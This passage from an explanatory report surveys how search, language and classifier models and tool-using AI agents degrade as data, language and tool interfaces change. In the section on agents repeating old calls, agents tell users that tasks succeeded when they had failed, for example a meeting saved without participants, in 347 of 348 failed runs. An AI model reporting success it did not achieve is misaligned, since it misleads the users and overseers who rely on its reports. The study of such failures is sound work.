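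| What the score measures | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the first 50 | 0.978 | 1 |
| Relevance and variety in the first 10 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Share of needed facts in the first 20 | 0.692 | 14 |

The changes make little difference to someone choosing a model by the older test. On relevance and variety, the best model of 2024 came second in 2025, scoring 0.480 against the new leader's 0.482. However, the questions were the same in both years, so the test covers changes in the documents but not in what people ask.

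### Web and scientific search

LongEval is a series of public tests for search systems in which both the questions and the documents change over time. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports results on data from the French search engine Qwant. Research teams could build their systems on data from June 2022 to February 2023, and the systems then had to handle later months without retraining. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the first ten results.

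| System | March 2023 | May 2023 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team RACOON's best system | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| Boosting pages that were relevant in earlier months | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
| Team RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |

The ranking of the systems changed little. Kendall's tau was 0.930 between March and May and 0.893 between March and August, so only about 5% of pairs had swapped order by August. The winner changed, but someone who chose RACOON's system in March would have been only 0.013 below the best score in August.

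The most effective systems were not the most stable. RACOON's system lost about a third of its score by August, while BM25 lost about a tenth. RACOON's method and the boosting method both used evidence about which pages had been relevant in earlier months. That evidence gave them a large lead in March but probably became less useful as the pages and searches changed. Both methods were still far ahead of BM25 in August.

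BM25 has no trained model to go out of date, so its decline must come from changes in the searches, the documents or the relevance judgments. A falling score therefore doesn't prove that a model has become stale, so LongEval also measures how each system's lead over BM25 changes.

The order was less stable for scientific papers. Kendall's tau between late 2024 and January 2025 was 0.500, which means about a quarter of the pairs of systems swapped order. The top three systems were also different. Chance may explain part of this, because the earlier test had only 99 queries.

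Scores fell much further in the 2026 edition. Wu and Yang (2026), who took part, report in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* that BM25's score fell 48% between spring and autumn 2025. One of their own systems searched the full text of papers instead of only titles and abstracts, and also used publication dates. Its score fell 37%, and it was their highest-scoring system in all three periods.

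## Language use: text models tested on later years

Unlike BM25, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from old text which words tend to follow one another and what they usually mean. Classifiers that sort text, for example into abusive and acceptable comments, learn similar patterns from labelled examples. People keep changing how they write, in three ways that affect these models differently:

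- **New words**, such as "covid", change P(x), the distribution of inputs. The correct answer for any older sentence stays the same.
- **Old words with new meanings** change P(y | x). "Gammon" used to mean ham and is now also a political insult, so the same comment may call for a different answer.
- **New subjects in old words** change P(x), because familiar words such as "mask" and "distance" occur in new combinations. The correct answer for a given sentence usually stays the same.

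A new word can also act like concept drift if the model uses a fixed word list. If "covid" isn't on the list, the model receives "covid is a lie" as "is a lie", which referred to something else in earlier text. The missing word has the same effect as the missing education variable in Cai and colleagues' census example.

### Predicting the news of 2018 and 2019

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind made an early measurement of how much worse language models perform on text newer than their training data. In *Mind the Gap*, they trained models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained control models on equally large collections that included other articles from those two years.

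They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time.

| Text | Control | Trained to 2017 | Increase | Share of control's training data from 2018–19 |
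|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% | 14.5% |

The increase was largest where the control had the most recent data, so the 16% partly reflects how recent that data was. The gap widened over the two test years on all three collections.

Perplexity rose fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. The older model did badly on names such as "Bolsonaro" and "Pompeo". On 287 words that had newly become common, such as "Novichok", its perplexity was 110, compared with 22 for all words. The model could copy one of these words without having learned it, provided an earlier use was still within the text it could draw on. Perplexity was 695 the first time one of the words appeared in an article. The second time,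 it was 76 if the first use was still within that text and 2,719 if not.

A model with 60% more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had about 5.5% lower perplexity but fell behind at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller control was better than the larger, outdated model. Both were tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show how much a far larger increase in size would help.

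### Forty points on one task, one on another

A 6% rise in perplexity doesn't show how many decisions will be wrong. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, tested the effect on decisions in eight tasks. They took GPT-2, a language model already trained on general text (pretraining), and trained it further on labelled examples from one period (fine-tuning). They then used the same test data to compare models fine-tuned on examples from different periods.

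They scored most tasks by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the model flags). They scored summaries by overlap with a reference text. The table gives the average points lost per year between training and testing for six of the tasks.

| Task | Points lost per year |
|---|---|
| Political party of a tweet's author | 7.72 |
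| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summary of a news article | 1.38 |
| Main angle of a news article | 0.98 |
| Type of name in a tweet (person, place or organisation) | 0.96 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

Over five years, the loss was as much as 40 points for predicting political party and as little as one point for Yelp. Two of these tasks use tweets, so fast-changing language alone can't explain the difference. "Finola" is a person's name in any year, but whether a complaint about the president comes from a Democrat or a Republican depends on who is president.

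A model trained on politicians' tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about the same as random guessing. This was partly due to label shift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020.

Luu and colleagues then compared two repairs, extra pretraining on unlabelled text and new labelled examples.

| Training | Party, tweets of 2020 | Type of scientific term, abstracts of 2010–2016 |
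|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| Old labels, extra pretraining on old text | 47.5 | 66.4 |
| Old labels, extra pretraining on recent text | 50.8 | 66.8 |
| Recent labels, no extra pretraining | 78.0 | 72.5 |

Recent labels helped far more than extra pretraining on both tasks. Extra pretraining did help with scientific terms, but old abstracts worked almost as well as recent ones, so the benefit came mainly from more scientific text, whatever its date.

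Newer work on a larger model also found that recent labels were more useful. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities. With the same number of labelled examples, accuracy in the following year was on average 2.6 percentage points higher when they used only the latest year's labels than when they drew on all past years.

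### Continued pretraining on newer text

Later pretraining is more useful for a general-purpose model, which has no single set of labels to update. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year of web text. The models' predictions got steadily worse as the gap between training and test year grew, and they worsened faster when the test year came after the training year. Some of the shift in the text came from how it was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three of their datasets, widened its coverage, and the number of websites in the data doubled or tripled.

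In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested ways of keeping a model current by giving it 114 monthly Common Crawl collections, dated from May 2013 to July 2024, one at a time. The table's figures, converted from their results, are average differences in perplexity from a model trained from scratch on everything up to July 2024.

| Method | Older months | Current month | Later months |
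|---|---|---|---|
| Train on new text only | +9% | −1% | +16% |
| Half new text, half old, with smaller updates over time | 0% | +2% | +17% |
| Retrain from scratch every two years | 0% | +4% | +18% |

Training on new text alone made the model worse on older text. Replay, which mixes old text into the training data, prevented this and matched or beat periodic retraining with 2.6 times less computation. But no method improved performance much on text from later months, some of them many years ahead. Frequent updates shorten the time a model is out of date, but they don't prepare it for later changes in language.

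Replay improved predictions for mathematics questions and for the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995. But it made predictions worse for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library.

Updating can also change answers that used to be right. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models on web text crawled after the models' training cutoffs (the dates of the latest text in their original training data). Five of the six then scored better on questions about later news. Five also scored better on questions about earlier news, probably because the new crawls revisited many old pages.

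The averages don't show how many individual answers changed. On true-or-false questions about later news, OLMo2-7B corrected 25% of its answers but got another 13% wrong that it had previously got right. The net gain was 12 points, but the new errors could still disrupt a procedure built around particular answers.

### What current documents repair

People now use language models for questions about recent events and publications, where a missing fact can lead to a wrong action. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models check whether cited works exist. On papers from a later period, the share of real papers flagged as false rose by 35 to 62 percentage points for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick. A writer who trusted these checks would delete many genuine references. The changes were far smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which have later cutoffs.

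The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search system finds current documents and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can copy the answer from them instead of relying on its training data. Lazaridou and colleagues showed early on why this works. They tested models on who held various government offices in 2019, and accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training data ended earlier. But when they supplied news articles from 2009 with questions about them, a model trained on data to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on data to the end of 2009.

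Retrieval depends on finding the right version of a document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that if a company changes a notice period from 30 days to 60, both versions match a question about notice almost equally well. It cites a version-tracking system that answered 90% of such questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15–40% of the time when a fact had changed. Yadav's company develops an alternative, so those figures need independent testing.

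The search component is usually a trained model too. As language changes, its matches can get worse without any error message, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026). This adds to the problems with changing document collections in Tmall's search engine and LongEval. Retrieval also can't find information that nobody has written down, and a new insult may circulate for months before any document explains it.

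### From a changed word to a removed comment

Suppose a newspaper's software removes a comment when the probability of abuse is at least 0.2. Leaving abuse up has a loss of 4, and removing an acceptable comment has a loss of 1. The classifier starts with odds of abuse of 1 to 15, a probability of about 6%, and multiplies the odds by a factor for each word in its vocabulary that appears in the comment.

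A known insult with a factor of 10 raises the odds that a comment is abusive to 10 to 15, a probability of 0.4, so the software removes the comment. The classifier has no factor for a new insult, so its estimate stays at 6% and the comment stays up, although the true probability of abuse is also 0.4. By the earlier formula, the excess loss is 5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1. "Gammon" causes the same error if the classifier learned it as a word for ham.

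A new subject can cause the opposite error. Suppose people in the training data mostly wrote "virus" to insult others, so the classifier gives the word a factor of 5, which raises the estimated probability to 0.25. In a pandemic, most people who write "virus" mean the disease, and the true probability may be 0.05. The software still removes the comment, with an excess loss of 0.75.

Monthly retraining helps more with slang than with a sudden event. Suppose new slang causes the model to miss one more abusive comment a day in the first month, two more a day in the second, and so on. Without retraining, the newspaper leaves up 630 of these comments in six months. If each monthly retraining teaches the model all the slang that has appeared so far, the newspaper leaves up 180. If a sudden event instead causes the model to miss ten more comments a day, 300 stay up in the first month, before the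 first retraining.

COVID-19 quickly changed the vocabulary of reader comments at a large German newspaper. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied 256,173 comments submitted from November 2018 to June 2020. Moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5%. The most frequent new word in November and December 2019 appeared 58 times. "Corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April.

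Justen and colleagues trained one classifier on comments from before the test period, which began in November 2019. They trained a control classifier on the same number of comments from the full time span, with about a third from the test months.

| Month | F1, earlier comments only | F1, control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
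| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The control also got worse, so the gap measures the effect of outdated training data better than the fall in the first column does. The gap was no more than about 0.05 before March and at least 0.085 in every month afterwards.

The published figures don't show whether the extra errors were mostly missed abuse or wrongly flagged comments. They must be averages over abusive and acceptable comments, because F1 for a single class always lies between precision and recall, and the March F1 was below both precision (0.633) and recall (0.603). If they are simple averages, the mean of the two error rates rose from 34% in November to 40% in March. If both error rates equalled that mean, then among 1,000 comments with the newspaper's usual share of abuse, the software would leave up about 26 abusive comments in March, compared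 with 22 in November, and wrongly remove about 371 acceptable ones, compared with 317. Even the November classifier was far too inaccurate to remove comments by itself.

Justen and colleagues envision a system where moderators review flagged comments. This corrects wrongful flags but not missed abuse, because nobody checks the comments that the software passes. New insults that it misses therefore never reach the training data, much as Instacart got few reports on groceries that its app had hidden.

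In *Stop Asian Hate!*, Nghiem and Morstatter (2021) found that established detectors systematically missed anti-Asian hate speech that emerged on social media during the pandemic, so platforms relying on them would have left those posts up.

### Error rates from 2017 to 2022

*HALTT* (2026), which introduces a historical dictionary of hateful terms, describes sharp losses over time as a consistent finding for hate-speech classifiers. But a classifier's score can fall without it becoming worse at recognising hate. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on non-hateful ones. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones.

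The scores also suggest another cause, a fall in the share of hateful posts. For one class, F1 = 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of correct answers in that class and E is the total number of errors across both classes. The two classes' F1 scores for a year therefore determine the proportions of correct answers in each class and of errors. The Moderation API, a commercial system, flagged almost nothing, so its scores also give the approximate share of hateful posts, about 50% in 2017 and 30% in 2022. The table gives approximate error rates, calculated from these shares, for GPT-4o and for Perspective, a commercial tool for flagging toxic comments.

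| System and year | F1, hateful posts | Hateful posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Flagged posts that were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2017 | 0.76 | 20% | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, 2022 | 0.60 | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| Perspective, 2017 | 0.49 | 65% | 7% | 84% |
| Perspective, 2022 | 0.44 | 67% | 8% | 65% |

Both systems missed about the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017. GPT-4o wrongly flagged acceptable posts somewhat more often in 2022, but the 2017 sample seems to contain only about 60 acceptable posts, so the rise may be due to chance. F1 fell mainly because hateful posts made up a smaller share of the 2022 sample. That smaller share may reflect how the dataset's creators chose the posts.

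If a site had removed every post that GPT-4o flagged, about a quarter of the posts removed in 2017 and about half of those removed in 2022 would have been acceptable.

A second experiment isolated the effect of new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage of the same meaning. The correct answer stayed the same, so a model that changed its answer must have been wrong on one of the two versions. GPT-3.5 changed its answer in 15% of the pairs, GPT-4o in 9% and Perspective in 3%.

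### Tasks on which the years cost almost nothing

In the tests by Luu and colleagues, models' performance at predicting Yelp ratings barely declined, probably because reviewers keep using words like "beautiful" and "amazing" in the same sense. The vocabulary of the reviews also changed much less than that of most other texts in the study. Reading comprehension performance was unaffected because the article given to the model contained the answer.

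Tests of reasoning give a similar result. *Test of Time* (2025) used scientific papers from before and after the models' training cutoffs. Performance usually fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the papers, but it didn't fall on multi-step questions that a language model had written from them. *Test of Time* attributes the difference to the rewriting, which made the source material hard to recognise. A model that has read a paper can fill in the blanks from memory, so a fall after the cutoff may reflect a lack of memorised text rather than a loss of skill.

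*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, also found no steady decline before the cutoff. Six of nine models did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on older ones, although only 36 puzzles were from that period. Some models did worse on the 56 latest puzzles, but the sample is too small to tell whether those puzzles were unfamiliar or harder. Three of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, had cutoffs as late as June 2026, so the latest puzzles weren't new to them.

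The effect of newer text can differ by task, even for the same model. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer scientific papers when predicting citations, but better on newer articles when answering questions about the news. The news questions ended in 2020, years before the model's release, so their dates affected the score even though none of the events was recent.

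Thomas and colleagues recommend judging a model by its latest results on the task in question. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the most recent year's score alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting it from the average of all past years.

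## Tool interfaces: AI agents on updated servers

An AI agent does tasks such as booking a meeting or a train ticket by calling tools. The model reads a description of each available tool, writes a call, receives the result and chooses the next step. It continues until it tells the user the task is done. Both the descriptions and the results are inputs to the model, and whoever runs the tools can change either at any time.

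### What the model receives from a server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, sets out how agents and tools communicate. A program called a server offers one or more tools. Each tool has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which lists the fields a call should contain. When the list of tools changes, the server should notify any agent software subscribed to such notices. If a server changes only what a tool returns, the list stays the same, so the server need not notify the agent software.

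A reworded tool description is input shift. Concept drift occurs when the same user request needs a different call than before. Differences between existing interfaces could cause this. Tasks in the to-do app Todoist have a priority from 1 to 4, and Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience Rot* that 1 is the highest priority in some of its interfaces and the lowest in others. If a company moved an agent between two interfaces that order priorities differently, the agent could mark urgent tasks as the least urgent without triggering an error message.

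### How often servers change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 remote MCP servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Servers that failed often returned "bad request" or "internal server error", which the paper attributes to updates that left parts of the software incompatible. More than a quarter of the servers didn't work even at the start, so the sample probably includes many abandoned projects.

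When a server stops working, the agent gets an error and can look for another server, but changes to working tools are harder to notice. Liu and colleagues also collected the release histories of 515 servers, with about 18 versions each. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. These figures compare the first and latest versions regardless of the time between them, so they don't give a monthly rate.

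In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) found that 11.9% of the entries in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, changed over 30 days. The entries describe whole servers, so individual tools may have changed more or less often. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, and three-quarters of the servers that Bharti observed repeatedly never changed. A team's exposure to these changes therefore depends heavily on which servers it uses.

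### Five rounds of updates

Liu and colleagues then tested how well agents handled changed tools. They used 123 servers with 1,272 tools, and 201 tasks that needed 4.37 calls on average. Many old versions of real servers no longer ran, so Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the changes. In each round, it applied one of 11 kinds of change to a server and kept the existing functions working. DeepSeek-Chat scored how fully each of 12 models completed the tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows six of the models.

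| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

GPT-5.4's 13.7% loss is a drop of one point on the ten-point scale, not a 13.7% increase in failed tasks. Llama's score had little room to fall because it was low on the original servers too. Claude Opus 4.6 started level with GPT-5.4 and lost less than half as much, so a large loss isn't inevitable for a capable model.

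Adding a tool lowered the score the most, by 0.96 points. Adding one while rewriting the descriptions of related tools lowered it by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description alone lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, while replacing a tool or dropping some of its fields raised it slightly. These estimates are rough because when a server had several changes, Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally among them.

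In one task, an edit to a tool's description misled an agent even though the old call would still have worked. The user wanted morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, the agent searched by city and found all of them. The new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent looked up the codes, searched between only two stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell from a perfect 10 to 5. Across the three strongest models, planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while badly formed calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly.

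Three additions to the agent raised GPT-5.4's score after the fifth round. A separate planning step raised it from 6.24 to 6.52, reflection (reviewing its own attempts) to 6.60, and a memory of earlier workflows to 6.71. Memory thus recovered nearly half of the point GPT-5.4 had lost. However, Liu and colleagues tested these additions only on the changed servers, so the additions might have helped just as much on the original ones.

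The size of the losses is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could solve with the original tools, so a change was more likely to lower scores than raise them. They then ran 86 tasks on 50 real historical versions, where GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than on the current versions and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.1% lower. Human developers wrote those versions, but this comparison moves from newer tools to older ones, which may have lacked features the tasks needed.

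### Newer models and saved instructions

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six successive versions of a large tool collection. GPT-5.5, running in the coding agent Codex, did best, completing 42.3% of tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 41.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 30.0%. These figures are averages over all six versions, so they don't show how many failures came from changes between versions. Some failures came from the size of the collection, since an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did better when the researchers gave it only the relevant current tools.

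Qiao and colleagues also let agents save instructions, or "skills", from earlier tasks. On the first version of the tools, all four methods beat an agent without skills. On the third and fifth versions, one of the methods did worse than having no skills. With GPT-5.5, updating the saved skills step by step as tools changed gave a 40.8% success rate, leaving them alone gave 39.6%, and rebuilding them all, which used the most resources, gave 39.0%.

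### Renamed fields, outdated examples and distractor tools

*MCPEvol-Bench* changed several things at once. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) separately tested three kinds of change that leave a tool's function the same. It used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 300 requests that each needed one kind of tool.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
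|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples or promotional wording in the description | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.013 |
| Renamed or reordered fields | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.007 |
| One distractor tool with a similar description | 0.757 | 0.710 | 0.047 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.050 |

The loss from renaming was two requests out of 300 and may be due to chance. The distractor accounted for nearly all of the combined loss, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that new tools do the most harm. A team that reviews only edits to its existing tools would miss the addition of a new one, which is the most damaging change.

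Chattopadhyay and colleagues then added a repair step that runs before the tool does. A program checks each call against the current schema. If the call is invalid, the program sends the model a list of the errors and prompts it for a corrected call. If the model hasn't named a tool, it must first choose one from the list of tools.

After the changes, repair raised accuracy on the 300 requests from 0.717 to 0.813. It recovered 19 of the 22 answers that had been right before the changes and wrong after them. On a second set of 200 requests, with more severe changes, it raised accuracy from 0.580 to 0.805 and recovered 33 of 45 such answers. In separate runs, simply asking again raised accuracy by only one or two points, so most of the gain came from the list of errors. Repair also corrected some mistakes unrelated to the changes, so accuracy ended up higher than it had been before the changes.

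The extra step used 33% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on the first set and 47% more on the second. It worked much less well with Llama 4 Scout, recovering only one of 11 lost answers, because the model often failed to name a tool. GPT-4o-mini had little lost accuracy to recover, as its accuracy had fallen only from 0.865 to 0.840.

A Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog clarifies that servers should return input errors in a form that lets the model correct its call. This helps only if the server rejects the call, and some servers accept calls that no longer do what the agent intended.

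### Agents that repeat an old call

Xu and colleagues studied this problem with a calendar, a task list and a mail program. In one test, an agent schedules a meeting and correctly puts the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar then renames the field "guests" and updates its schema. The agent still uses "attendees" for the next meeting. The calendar accepts the call but ignores the unknown field, so it saves a meeting without participants. The agent tells the user that everything is arranged.

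The researchers compared agents that had already done a similar task with agents that had not. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. "Incomplete" documentation gave the range of a value, such as 1 to 4, but not its meaning.

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the same version | Earlier task on another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
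| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Experience from earlier tasks was very useful to agents while the tool stayed the same, but harmful once it had changed. After a change, success fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. Agents with an earlier task to copy searched the documentation in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete, they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

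Renaming fields did almost no harm in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test because the model had no earlier call to copy. Liu and colleagues found that memory helps, but the changes they tested kept the old functions working, so a record of an old workflow would usually have remained valid. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the old call no longer worked as intended, and storing the experience in a memory file instead of the conversation reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

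Telling agents that the service had been updated raised success from 46% to just 50%. Two other instructions, placed next to the user's request, did more:

| Instruction | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Read back the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Where an instruction appears also affects whether agents follow it. When Xu and colleagues put an instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a conversation), success fell to 29%. The agents followed the instruction for the earlier task but almost never for the later one.

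Reading back the result is safer when the documentation may be incomplete, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. With complete documentation, it raised success after a change by 45 percentage points. Given that gain, if a wrong booking costs 50 times as much as the extra calls, reading back is worthwhile when the chance of a change since the last use is above 1 / (0.45 × 50), or about 4%.

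A checking program that rejects unknown fields would catch "attendees", but not a priority of 1 that now means the lowest, because 1 is still a valid value. Some models avoid both errors. Qwen3.8-Flash, for example, read back its result every time without being told to, and nearly always recovered.

### How errors accumulate over several calls

Most of these tests measure success on whole tasks, and a task usually needs several correct calls. If each of n calls succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. For four calls, this is 0.81 when p is 0.95 and 0.66 when p is 0.90, so a change that lowers the success rate of every call by 5 percentage points lowers that of the task by about 16 points. If only one of the four calls uses the changed tool, the task succeeds with probability 0.95³ × 0.90, or 0.77.

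A loss of this size can change whether a company should use the agent. Suppose a failed task costs 10 and giving the task to a person costs 3. The person is cheaper when the agent's probability of failure exceeds 0.3. If a task takes four calls and each succeeds with probability 0.95, the agent fails with probability 0.19 and is cheaper than the person. If each call's probability of success falls to 0.90, the agent fails with probability 0.344, and a company that keeps using it has an excess loss of 10 × (0.344 − 0.3) = 0.44 per task.

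Calls are often not independent, which can make the formula too optimistic or too pessimistic. It is too pessimistic when failures fall on the same tasks. If 5% of tasks depend on a broken server and all four of their calls fail, 95% of calls succeed, and so do 95% of tasks. Changes were similarly concentrated in Bharti's registry, where 1.47% of entries changed on a typical day. Compounding that rate gives 36% after 30 days, three times the measured share, because the same servers kept changing. The formula is also too pessimistic if the agent can correct its mistakes. If each of four calls has a 95% chance of success and the agent corrects half of its failures, the task succeeds 90% of the time.

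If failures never fall on the same task, the formula slightly overestimates success, because 80% of tasks would succeed instead of 81%. A success rate that falls from call to call has a much larger effect. If the four calls succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.86, each given that the earlier calls were right, the task succeeds with probability 0.67. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a decline of this kind in long runs, where average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

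In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), estimates of long-task success based on short-task success are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were like four short ones in a row, it would have completed 33.0% of the long ones, but it completed only 22.2%. The average over ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that the same calculation gives. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfalls to agents persisting in their mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the calculation already counts a task with one uncorrected mistake as a failure. Harder steps in the longer tasks, or a success rate that falls during the run, would explain the shortfalls better.

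A wrong result early in a chain of tool calls can also make later calls wrong, even when the model chooses them correctly based on that result. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of tools in which each tool returned a number, and the next tool depended on whether that number was odd or even. In chains of six, Llama 3.1 8B made 57% of calls correctly when given a correct history, but 18% when it worked from its own results. Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 calls, so these losses depend strongly on the model.

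Much of the fall in Llama's score comes from the scoring method, which compared every call with one fixed sequence of answers. After an error, the model could return to that sequence only by luck. Noorain and colleagues then scored each call by whether it followed correctly from the number the model had. By that measure, an earlier error made Llama's later calls only 15% less likely to be right. The user still gets a wrong answer, but most of the calls that led to it look normal.

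Agents often have the information they need to notice an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice an error and recover.

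### Checking that a tool is still the same

A team can also check the tool itself before an agent relies on it. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the tool's answers rather than its descriptions, because an update or an attacker can change what a tool does without changing its description. When a team approves a tool, ProbeID records the tool's answers to as many as 512 test inputs. Later it sends a random selection of the same inputs, ignores details such as timestamps, and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much from the recorded ones.

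The number of test inputs needed depends on how many answers have changed. If a tool now answers 5% of inputs differently, 32 random inputs all miss the change with probability 0.95³², or 0.19, and 64 miss it with probability 0.04. This calculation treats any difference in an answer as a change, which is too strict for tools whose answers normally vary. With ProbeID's original threshold, which allowed for random variation, a change affecting 5% of inputs went undetected on 14 of 22 tools.

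Chen and colleagues also repeatedly ran the same test inputs on 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools returned different answers although their version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools with new content, and three others changed after reinstallation brought in a different version of a library they depended on. None of the changes appeared malicious. The recorded answers are a fixed reference window, so after each legitimate update someone has to approve the tool again and record new answers.

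In an agent test, researchers replaced tools on four servers with altered copies that had the same descriptions. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools. One gave answers that depended on previously stored data, which the test inputs never created, and the other accepted only seven different test inputs. The benchmark counted every task as successful in both cases, so an operator who watched only the success rate would have seen no problem.

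Checking each tool with all its recorded inputs took up to 512 calls, which can take minutes with a slow remote tool. Comparing answers exactly needed far fewer calls and let wrong values through only from the same two tools. The method also requires read-only tools or an isolated copy for testing, since a test call to a payment tool could move real money.

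## Changed results with no error message: Cloudflare and software upgrades

A company's own software can disrupt a model's inputs just as an outside tool can. Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that delivers pages and blocks attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to the permissions on one of its databases corrupted a file that lists the inputs for a machine-learning model, making many of those websites unreachable for about three hours. Cloudflare's newer software stopped and showed visitors an error page, while its older software kept running without an error and gave every visitor a score of zero.

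### A file with too many rows

The model estimates whether a person or a bot (an automated program) sent each request. Cloudflare calls the model's inputs "features". According to the post-mortem Cloudflare (2025) published the same day, every five minutes a database query rebuilds the file that lists these features. The company then sends the file to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

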